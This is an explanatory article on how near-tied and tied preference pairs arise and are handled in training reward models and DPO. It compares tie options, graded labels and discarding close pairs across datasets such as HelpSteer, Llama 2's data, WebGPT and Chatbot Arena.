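# Ties and near-ties in preference data: tie options, graded labels and whether to discard close pairs

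## What is a near-tied preference pair, and what can be done with one?

Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better or the two as tied. Paid raters, users or another model provide the labels. Training on many thousands of these pairs shifts the assistant towards the tone, length and content that people tend to favour.

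Some preference pairs are hard to label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints one in which a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asks for an explanation. Both responses describe a thought experiment, but one presents it as Schrödinger's objection to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other as an illustration of the absurd results that quantum mechanics seems to give. The raters disagreed about which was better, and the paper classifies the case under complexity, meaning that the responses assume different amounts of background. A physics student might pick the first and a newcomer the second, and plenty of people would be content with either, but the data collector still has to record a label.

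### How a label becomes a training signal

A reward model gives each response a score, and developers train it so that preferred responses score higher. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. Write d for the reward difference, the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns d into a probability: the first response wins with probability

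σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

A decisive pair is one with a declared winner. If the winner is listed first, the training loss for the pair is −log σ(d), which is small when the model gives the winner a high probability. The loss is 0.05 at d = 3, 0.69 at d = 0 and 3.05 at d = −3. The size of its slope, σ(−d), is the gradient weight, which measures how strongly the pair influences the model's update. The weight is 0.95 at d = −3, where the model strongly favors the loser, 0.5 at d = 0, and 0.05 at d = 3, where the model strongly favors the winner.

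The traditional next step is reinforcement learning. The developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting (reference) model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability π and the reference model's probability π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a difference of two rewards the prompt term cancels, which leaves

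d = β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. The loss is again −log σ(d). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, therefore trains the language model on preference pairs directly, raising the log-probability of the winner and lowering that of the loser with the same weight σ(−d), times β. At β = 0.1, a d of 0.2 means that training has multiplied the odds of the first response against the second by about 7.4. A d of 3 corresponds to a factor of around ten trillion, which is less outlandish than it sounds, because the probability of a whole response is a product over all its tokens.

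### Why close pairs are noisy

Suppose the true scores of two responses differ by 0.2, and a rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, without haste or bias. The rater picks the better response only 55% of the time, since σ(0.2) is 0.55. If the true scores differ by 3, the same rater chooses the better one about 95% of the time.

More labels would show whether one response has a real lead, but it takes a great many. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the standard approximation 2.63/δ² for the number of decisive judgments needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a real lead at a 5% significance level, where δ is the distance of the win probability from one half. For a win probability of 55%, that is roughly 1,050 judgments. Lee compares whole models, but the arithmetic is the same for one pair shown to many independent raters. The datasets that Zhang and colleagues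 studied have three to five raters per pair.

Real raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). Random choices would match the earlier ones about half the time. The gap is in the expected direction, but the counts are small enough for chance to explain it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for whole systems. Experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the comparison kept only a strong, a middling and a weak one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that when most pairs are close, with preference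 probabilities near one half, careful and careless raters produce statistically similar labels, so an audit needs many samples to tell them apart.

The plain loss treats the 55% pair and the 95% pair the same way. Both enter training as "the first response won", and for both the loss keeps falling however large d gets, as though the right probability were 100%. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes the same criticism of reward models and says that ignoring strength can lead to overfitting on noisy data.

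The errors would cancel if there were enough labels. If a thousand ideal raters labelled the pair with a true difference of 0.2, then at d = 0.2 about 550 labels would pull d up with weight 0.45 each and 450 would pull it down with weight 0.55 each, so the two sides would balance. A single label is balanced only by what the model learns from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. A pair that the model correctly scores as tied also keeps pulling with weight 0.5, about ten times as hard as a pair it has already separated by 3. As training goes on and the model gets the clear pairs right, more of the remaining pull comes from the close ones.

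### True gaps, declared ties and small score gaps

A near-tie, strictly, is a pair whose true quality gap is so small that raters often disagree on the winner. Nobody can observe the true gap, so researchers use the win rate. Lee calls a comparison a near-tie when the observed rate lies within a chosen distance of one half. This is a sensible proxy, but a rate near one half can have other causes. Raters may have firm and opposite tastes. In 11% of one dataset and 15% of another, Zhang and colleagues found raters on both sides who thought their favourite significantly better, and they trace over 75% of disagreements to things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The judgments on a prompt may also be noisier. Khorasani and colleagues write the win probability as σ(gap/noise), so a gap of 0.2 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 5 both produce 55%,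 and researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from win-or-lose labels on that pair, however many they collect. One way to avoid this problem is to construct the near-tie. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) takes the winner of an ordinary pair, alters features that should not matter while approximately preserving those that should, and pairs the result with the original, with either version equally likely to take the winner's place.

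A tie, by contrast, is a label, assigned when a rater or the rule that built the dataset marks a pair as equal. Lee found ties concentrated in comparisons whose win rate is near one half, where the true gap seems small. The labels also depend on the raters. In the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one vendor's annotators gave many strong verdicts, while those of another vendor, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose verdicts at or near "equal". The paper suggests that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, although the prompts differed as well. A dataset can also contain ties that no rater chose. Raters for the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, yet about 1,900 of its 8,677 training pairs are labeled "equal" because each published label merges several people's judgments.

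A pair can also count as near-tied because a model gives its two responses nearly equal scores. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) had no human labels for tied translations, so they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the two non-identical translations with the closest scores as the tied pair, and the best and worst as the clear pair. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO on all the data and took the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt. Such pairs are easy to produce, but whether they are really close depends on the scorer, and scorers often favour one response when people judge the two to be tied. On pairs that most raters had called ties, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested still gave the response they scored higher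 an average win probability of 0.58 to 0.76. The model that averaged 0.76 on these pairs averaged only 0.84 on pairs with a clear human favourite.

Papers do not always distinguish these. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses "tie" for pairs whose responses are similarly good, pairs whose responses are similarly bad, and pairs for which the model being trained gives too little evidence either way. Whether a pair is a tie in the last sense can change from one training step to the next, even though the responses stay the same.

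### The options

A developer with a near-tie in hand can do one of five things, which differ in the term the pair contributes to the loss.

| Option | Contribution of the near-tie to the loss |
|---|---|
| Force a choice | −log σ(d), for whichever response the rater picked |
| Discard | nothing |
| Down-weight | −w log σ(d), with w between 0 and 1 |
| Soften the label | −t log σ(d) − (1−t) log σ(−d), with t the target probability that the first response wins |
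| Model ties | −log P(tie), if the label is a tie |

Raters can be forced to choose during annotation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gave them six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Raters favoured the second response, and this bias was strongest among the "slightly better" ratings, so the order of the responses seems to have decided some of the close pairs.

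Developers commonly discard near-tied pairs. Meta's Llama 3 team, according to Chen and colleagues, trained with DPO on pairs whose winner was "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those with similar responses, while the developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses and used a reward model to select the best and the worst. How much data is lost depends on which pairs count as too close. Khorasani and colleagues dropped only the pairs labelled equal, which removed about 6% of the HelpSteer3 training data and 22% of HelpSteer2. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also dropped the "slightly better" pairs after its retest, and 291 of 821 usable judgments remained.

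Down-weighting and softening keep the pair but reduce its label's influence. Both need a number, and an obvious source is a graded label, which gives the winner and the degree of preference. (Llama 2's developers instead used their graded scale to set a margin by which the winner must lead.) With a soft label of t = 0.55, the loss is lowest at d = 0.2 instead of at infinity. A tie gets t = 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. *RENEW* (2026) compared this treatment of ties with leaving them out, for models that learn to predict what happens in small puzzle environments, and found differences that were small and mostly within the error bars. Its labels came from a program that measured each prediction's error exactly, so its ties were exact too, whereas human near-ties are less clear-cut.

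Modelling ties explicitly means replacing the Bradley–Terry rule with one that allows a tie as well as a win for either side. The Rao–Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) models both do this, and Chen and colleagues built them into DPO. Training then pushes d up for pairs labelled as wins and towards zero for pairs labelled as ties.

The argument for discarding near-ties is that the choice of winner is nearly random, yet the plain loss acts on it with half its full strength. A developer who can easily sample more responses can also replace the discarded pairs with clearer ones.

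But discarding close pairs wastes labels that somebody has paid for, and Lambert puts the cost of collection efforts at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A tie also shows that two responses deserve about the same score, which a choice of winner alone does not. Even nearly random choices of winner are useful, because a single win-or-lose label reveals most about the score gap d when d is near zero, as measured by Fisher information, the usual statistical measure.

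## How do annotation schemes record ties and slight preferences?

How a developer can handle a near-tie depends on which answers the rating form allowed. If raters had to pick either the left or the right response, the data doesn't show that the choice was close. Some forms let raters answer "about the same" or "slightly better", and developers have variously used these labels, merged them with others or deleted them.

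### Early schemes

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers stored each preference or tie as a target distribution over the two clips. A tie put half the weight on each clip, a soft label of t = 0.5, so it still counted as evidence about the two scores. They left pairs that people could not compare out of the database.

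Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had raters compare two summaries of a Reddit post and mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Confidence differs slightly from the size of the quality gap, since a rater can be certain that one summary is slightly better. The reward model's loss used only which summary won. For quality control, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which each rater's labels should match the researchers' own judgment 80% of the time, and they used only labels above that level to choose between reward models. They found low-confidence labels less useful for training than the rest, but still better to include than to omit.

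Agreement was lower when the summaries were closer. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters comparing two samples from the same trained model to about 85% for the most proficient raters comparing a model's sample with the human-written summary. Those figures reflect both the rater's skill and the difficulty of the pair, but the researchers' agreement with one another also ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed among themselves. Some disagreement on close pairs may therefore come from overlooked details or differing standards, although discussion can also make people conform.

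Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons for OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser. The comparisons used a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". For training, they discarded the degree of preference by merging "much better" with "better", and kept ties as soft labels of 50%.

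Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time on WebGPT and 72% of the time on the summaries, but the two figures were calculated differently. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one rater chose a tie and the other picked a winner, while the summary researchers excluded every comparison on which either rater was indifferent. If a fifth of the WebGPT comparisons rated by two people paired a tie with a winner, the agreement rate on the rest would be about 79%.

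### Llama 2: a forced choice with four degrees

Meta offered no tie option when it collected training data for Llama 2. Raters wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, and had to choose one (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). They then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest degree works much like a tie, but raters who see no difference must still pick a side, so the label covers both these forced picks and real but tiny preferences.

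Raters judged helpfulness and safety separately. In the safety data they also recorded which responses were safe, and they had to pick a winner even in the 35% of pairs where neither was.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each batch for testing. On the helpfulness test data, the helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the rater's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. The safety reward model's accuracy on the safety test data fell more steeply across the same four labels, from 94.3% to 76.3%, 65.7% and 55.3%.

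The 55% accuracy in the lowest degree may mean that raters chose almost at random, leaving little to predict, or that the model missed small differences that raters saw. Touvron and colleagues mention both raters' subjectivity and their reliance on nuanced details. They add that raters agreed more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones, which fits the first explanation, but they don't give agreement rates by degree.

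The accuracies also imply a minimum share of close pairs. Overall, the helpfulness model agreed with the raters on 63.2% of the helpfulness test data. If that is an average over all test pairs, raters must have given at least a third of them one of the two lowest degrees, because a smaller share would make the average higher. The same reasoning gives more than half for safety, where the overall figure was 64.5%.

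That share grew during the project. A chart in the paper's appendix shows "negligibly better / unsure" pairs rising sharply from batch to batch while "significantly better" pairs declined. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the model, since they kept sampling responses from the newest version of Llama 2-Chat and raters increasingly had to compare two equally good answers. Meta also asked raters to move from simple prompts to more complex ones, which could have changed the ratings too. Later batches were much larger, and the last three hold 45% of all comparisons, so much of the dataset comes from the period with the most close calls.

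The margin Meta derived from these degrees improved accuracy mainly on the clearer pairs. To compare finished models with competitors, Meta instead used a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle.

### Separate scores and ties by subtraction

A dataset can contain ties even though nobody compared the responses. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Preferences can be calculated by subtracting one response's score from the other's, with a difference of zero counting as a tie. Zhang and colleagues did this with the individual ratings in the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, and treated a difference of 1 in the overall score as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They found that raters disagreed about the winner in 24% of pairs, not counting those where nobody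 had more than a slight preference.

Five-level rating scales are coarse. In the instructions for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a helpfulness score of 3 means a response is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and a 2 means it is partially helpful but misses the user's overall goal. Two mostly helpful responses both get a 3 even if one has much less room for improvement than the other.

NVIDIA could measure how much this matters because the same raters also compared the two responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, so the remaining 26.8% were tied. In direct comparisons, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of these tied pairs. Direct comparison produced ties in 22% of all pairs, but only about 15% were tied by both methods. The researchers had also tried training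 Bradley–Terry reward models on preferences derived from score differences, with lackluster results.

Ties also occur when a model assigns the scores. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset scored by GPT-4, *TODO* (2024) counted identical scores in 17.0% of 383,000 pairs. A smaller version, cut down to one pair per prompt for preference training, still had 12.1%.

### What a zero means in the HelpSteer preference data

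The six options in the direct comparisons were scored from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"), skipping 0. NVIDIA left out a neutral option to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters examine small differences more closely. Raters could decline to choose only by selecting "Neither response is valid", which was meant for pairs so bad that picking the better response was pointless.

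NVIDIA collected three to five ratings of each pair, kept the three closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It removed every pair whose retained ratings spanned more than two points, about 10% of the total. A pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be removed because its three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. NVIDIA also excluded the 22% with an overall score of 0 from reward-model training, because the researchers considered them low-confidence labels that might add noise. That left 7,118 pairs.

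Under these rules, ratings on opposite sides can stay within the two-point limit only if all of them are −1 or +1. Three such ratings average to a third of a point in one direction, which rounds to 0. A zero built from three ratings therefore always comes from a two-to-one split between raters who each saw a slight difference, and none of them called the responses equal. Behind every nonzero label, the retained raters all chose the same winner.

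The number of raters also affects the recorded label. With three raters, a two-to-one split of slight preferences becomes a zero. With five, a three-to-two split becomes "slightly better", because the three closest ratings are identical. The five-rater split is, if anything, more even, yet that pair enters training as a decisive preference while the three-rater pair is dropped.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* applied the same scale and averaging to 40,476 pairs, and removed any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid response. NVIDIA published the pairs with an overall score of 0, which are rarer than in HelpSteer2-Preference, but again did not train on them. Overall scores in the general, science and coding subsets cluster around −2 and +2, whereas those in HelpSteer2-Preference peak at 0.

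*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the individual votes in HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs whose raters could choose a tie. It counts each tie as half a vote for each side, uses the share of votes as a soft label, and discards only exactly even splits. A two-to-one split therefore stays in the data with a target of 0.67, whereas NVIDIA's own rule converts it to zero and leaves it out. However, the method loses the strength of each preference, because "much better" and "slightly better" both count as one vote.

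*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts graded labels of this kind on a single ordinal scale, where level 0 means that a rater finds the responses approximately equal or is unsure which is better. That definition fits WebGPT's "Equally good" well but a HelpSteer zero less well, since three raters with fairly definite but conflicting preferences can produce a zero.

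### "Tie" and "both are bad" on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for either model, a tie or "both are bad". The site added the "both are bad" option on 29 April 2023, within days of its first recorded votes. The released data labels this option "tie (bothbad)", so it is easy to lump together with ordinary ties. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) treated the two as separate outcomes.

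"Tie" and "both are bad" votes measure different things. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models "both are bad" as a vote that even the better answer falls below the voter's minimum standard. Such a vote records no winner, even if one answer is clearly better than the other.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found that voters' standards became stricter over time. In about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed, 17.1% were "both are bad", and that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share of ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones. The trend held when they followed the same voters over time and when they controlled for the kind of prompt. A dataset that pools votes from several years therefore mixes "both are bad" labels given under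 stricter and more lenient standards.

The tie rate depends on which models are paired. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4%, and 21.1% among pairs whose win rate was within ten points of 50%. The operators also affect the overall tie rate, because they deliberately concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the ranking was least certain (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In one public release of Arena conversations, *TODO* counted 29.4% of votes as tied, which is high enough that it probably includes "both are bad" votes.

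The site's ranking counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Some newer data from the same platform has no ties. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced Arena Webdev Preferences, 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, and removed all ties to ensure quality. It also removed pairs whose outputs differed by less than 5% of their characters, which would have removed some near-ties before anyone looked at the votes.

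### Shares and agreement compared

The table lists the published figures and a few derived from them by simple arithmetic. A dash means there is no figure to compare. Weighted Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Data | Possible answers | Ties and slight preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Nine-point confidence scale | — | 72% between raters, indifferent answers left out |
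| Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT | Five points, with "Equally good" | — | 73% between raters, tie against winner counted as half |
| Touvron and colleagues, helpfulness test data | Forced choice, four degrees | At least a third in the two lowest degrees | Reward model with raters: 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9%, 54.7%, from highest degree to lowest |
| UltraFeedback | Separate scores from GPT-4 | 17.0% equal | — |
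| *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness | Separate scores, 0 to 4 | 27% equal | κ = 0.791 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | −3 to +3, no neutral answer | 22% zero, 33% "slightly better" | κ = 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | −3 to +3, no neutral answer | About 6% zero | κ = 0.890 after filtering |
| MultiPref | Tie, slight or stronger preference | — | κ = 0.268 |
| Chatbot Arena | Either model, "tie", "both are bad" | 29.4% tied in one release; 17.1% "both are bad" on unchanged pairs | — |
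| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Five points, with "about the same" | 18% ties, 47% "slightly better" | Same side after three days: 73.9% for "much better", 58.6% for "slightly better" |

The high κ values for the NVIDIA data mostly reflect filtering. For HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement among the raw ratings was 0.489. Keeping the three closest ratings and removing the widest spreads raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. Deleting disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so the final figure applies to the remaining labels and is little evidence of how well people can judge close pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculated only 0.389 from the individual HelpSteer2 scores.

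This version of κ also gives little weight to disagreements about close pairs. The penalty depends only on the gap between two ratings, and is far larger for wide gaps than for narrow ones. Two raters who disagree about the winner, one at −1 and the other at +1, receive the same penalty as two who agree on the winner but rate it +1 and +3. A dataset can therefore score well on κ even if its raters often disagree about which response is slightly better.

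In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers tried to avoid similar responses. They generated about 100 pairs of responses for each participant, with one response in each pair written with access to the person's stored memories and the other without, and used an AI evaluator to select the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences. Participants still said the responses were "about the same" in 18% of the pairs they judged. A difference rated substantial by an AI evaluator may not matter to the person who asked.

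In that study's retest, a repeat counted as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response again. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counted as inconsistent, just as switching to the other response did, although it is a much smaller change. Participants had initially expressed a preference on all 75 repeated pairs, so the retest did not measure whether people who call two responses equal would do so again.

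## Does a tie option make the labels better, and what does a tie mean?

A tie option gives better labels if raters choose it when, and only when, they see no difference. Nobody can check whether they do this on ordinary pairs of responses, where the true quality gap is unknown, but food scientists can by serving the same product twice.

### Preferences between identical samples

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers paired preference tests in which both samples were the same product. In one set of experiments, people compared two servings of the same potato chips and marked a preference or "no preference" on a written form. Only about 30% marked "no preference", so roughly 70% reported a preference even though the servings were identical. Listing the option first, second or third on the form made no significant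 difference. Offering two or three kinds of "no preference" raised the total to as much as 60%.

The rate also depends on who is asked. In *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019), 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people each completed six comparisons of grapefruit juice, three of them between identical samples. Americans chose "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and Japanese participants for 9%. Neither group clearly favoured the first sample or the one with the higher code number.

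One likely cause is that asking for a preference implies that there is one to report. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, measured this pressure using pairs of identical chips, orange juices and cookies. Raters of chatbot responses get the same kind of request, but the food figures don't apply directly to them, because a rater can see that two texts match word for word, whereas two servings of chips always differ a little. Two paraphrases of the same answer would be closer to the food pairs.

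Scoring items separately seems to produce more ties than asking people directly which they prefer. Jeon and colleagues found more "no preference" results when they derived preferences from liking scores than when they asked for preferences directly. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* figures are consistent with this, although NVIDIA offered no tie option in the direct comparison.

### What the option changes

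Suppose 100 raters compare two responses. Forty think the first is better, 20 think the second is better, and 40 see no difference. If they must pick one and the undecided raters guess evenly, the result is 60 to 40. If the undecided raters can all choose "tie" and do so, the remaining votes are 40 to 20, which gives the first response 67% of them instead of 60%.

Real raters would produce only part of that gain. If 30% of the undecided choose "tie", as with the potato chips, the other 28 still guess, so the decisive votes are 54 to 34. The first response's share is then 61%, close to the forced result.

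Undecided raters may also guess unevenly. If 30 of the 40 pick the second response, the forced result is 50 to 50 and the first response's lead disappears. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on consumer product testing, warns that when people can't tell two products apart, chance determines their choices and biases the results. Shuffling the order of the responses cancels a habit of picking the second one, at least over many pairs, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

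In theory, a labeller who abstains when unsure can be far more useful than one who guesses. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) analyses an algorithm that searches for a boundary point on a scale by asking which side of it various points lie on. In a simple version of the problem, at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, a labeller who guesses may be wrong up to 45% of the time, while one who abstains may decline to answer up to 90% of the time but is otherwise always right. Locating the boundary to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 questions with the guesser and 100 with the abstainer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm that ignores the abstentions does nearly as well, so the benefit comes from the remaining answers being correct. The analysis assumes that someone who may abstain never answers wrongly, which is plainly untrue of people comparing identical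 juices.

A tie option also helps to separate indifference from divided taste, which forced choice can't do. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) discuss the "identicality norm" in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. This norm is the share of people who state a preference between identical samples in a given product category. Suppose identical samples produce 35% for each side and 30% "no preference", while two different recipes produce 45% for each side and only 10% "no preference". The recipes are level overall, but more people state a preference between them than between identical samples, so taste is probably divided. A forced choice would give 50 to 50 in both cases.

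This only works if the norm is measured accurately. With 100 people and a true "no preference" rate of 30%, the observed rate can easily fall between 21% and 39%. Christensen and colleagues show that the original test, which relies on a known norm, produces too many false differences unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They recommend tests that compare the two sets of answers and work well at ordinary sample sizes.

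In sensory testing, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" option.

### What a tie can stand for

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list, and a rater marks two answers as tied. The tie could have several causes, and training should handle it differently depending on the cause.

If both functions work and differ only in their variable names, they should get equal scores, so a soft label of 0.5 is the right target.

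An experienced programmer might prefer a short answer, while a beginner might prefer one with a long explanation. A rater who weighs both advantages may call it a tie. Equal scores would then suit the average user but neither of these two, and a developer who wants to serve both needs to know which kind of user is asking, or to collect a label for each criterion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in MultiPref, where one response to a request for blue cocktails goes straight to the recipes and the other opens with some friendly remarks. Two annotators preferred different responses, which the paper treats as disagreement. It reserves "tie" for indifference, but when a single rater chooses a tie, the label doesn't show whether the rater was indifferent or saw a trade-off.

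The rater may also be unable to read Python. One function could then be much better than the other, and the label would contain no evidence about either. Suppose the true difference is 3 and the reward model already has it right. A soft label of 0.5 pulls the scores together with weight 0.45, while a correct win label pushes them apart with weight 0.05, so it takes nine or ten correct labels to offset one mistaken tie. Forcing this rater to guess would do just as much damage on average, because half the guesses would push the scores apart with weight 0.05 and half would pull them together with weight 0.95, for an average pull of 0.45. A tie button only helps here if the developer can tell "I can't judge" from "equal", and drops the pair or sends it to someone else.

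A rater who clicks "tie" without reading does the same damage, but probably on many pairs, so the developer has to find the rater rather than just drop one label. One way is to mix in pairs with an obvious winner.

Finally, both functions may crash. Equal scores are correct again, but both should be low, and the model can't learn that from the pair because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores. Learning it requires a separate label for whether each answer is acceptable, as in Meta's safety data.

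Some forms separate a few of these cases. In a blind comparison of model outputs, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge", and defined a tie as two responses that are equally good on the stated criterion. The last option still combines two of the cases above, since annotators were to use it both for wrong answers and for items that nobody could judge reliably.

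Economists have the same difficulty with surveys in which people choose between hypothetical goods or treatments. Balcombe and Fraser (2009), in *A General Treatment of Non-Response Data From Choice Experiments Using Logit Models*, explain "don't know" answers by how similar the options are. This explanation fits a rater who sees two equally good answers, but not one who can't read the code. Campbell and Erdem (2018) consider surveys that let people opt out of choosing, and conclude that people's reasons for opting out vary too much for any one analysis to be best. They advise fitting several models and comparing how well the data support each.

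### What predicts a draw on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's ranking treated a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on three public datasets, with 106,000 votes on text chats, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that handle images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in each.

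The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the two models' current ratings and then updating those ratings. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo, which is used in chess. Elo counts a draw as 0.5, so if the stronger model has an expected score of 0.75 and draws, its rating falls by a quarter of the maximum adjustment. The researchers then repeated the exercise, still predicting draws but no longer updating the ratings after them.

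Predictions improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online Bradley–Terry system, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small; on the search data, for instance, the Bradley–Terry system's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, with three possible outcomes. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer updates. Predictions of draws also improved.

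Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. If the usual draw rate is 35%, the first figure implies about 48% on the easiest prompts. Most models can answer a very easy question, and a factual one often has a single right answer. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were noticeably less common only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where they fell by between 4% and 11%.

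Lee found a much stronger link between ties and closeness, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the winner's lead across well-sampled Arena pairs. Lee measured closeness by each pair's head-to-head record, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings. The two analyses also seem to count different votes as ties. Lee's median tie rate was 11.4%, far below 30–40%, which suggests that the higher figure includes "both are bad" votes. Two models can both fail on a prompt whether or not they are close in strength, so including those votes would weaken the link.

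The results in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show a pattern closer to Lee's. When Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote both responses, participants preferred the one written without their stored memories by 59.5% to 30.7%, and called 9.8% of pairs about the same. With GPT-5.2, the result was much closer, 34.9% to 44.1%, and ties rose to 21.1%. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

Tang and colleagues' result is about rating models, and it doesn't imply that developers should drop ties when training a reward model. If two assistants both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the tie is little help in judging which assistant is stronger, but it is good evidence that the two responses deserve the same score, which is what a reward model has to learn. Dropping ties would also disproportionately remove easy and factual prompts.

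### Comparisons of rating forms for model outputs

Few studies have directly tested tie options on AI outputs. The most useful experiment would randomly assign raters to a form with or without a tie button, show both groups the same pairs of responses, and train a model on each set of labels. None of the following studies did that.

The largest study, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022), had 360 participants. Different groups each used one of six forms to judge text summaries and colour-enhanced images. The paper recommends showing several options at once and letting people indicate how far apart they are. The study can't show whether a tie option improves labels for pairs, because its only two-option form allowed ties. It did compare forced rankings of several items with rankings that allowed ties,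 but every form had an "I don't know" button, so nobody had to give a verdict.

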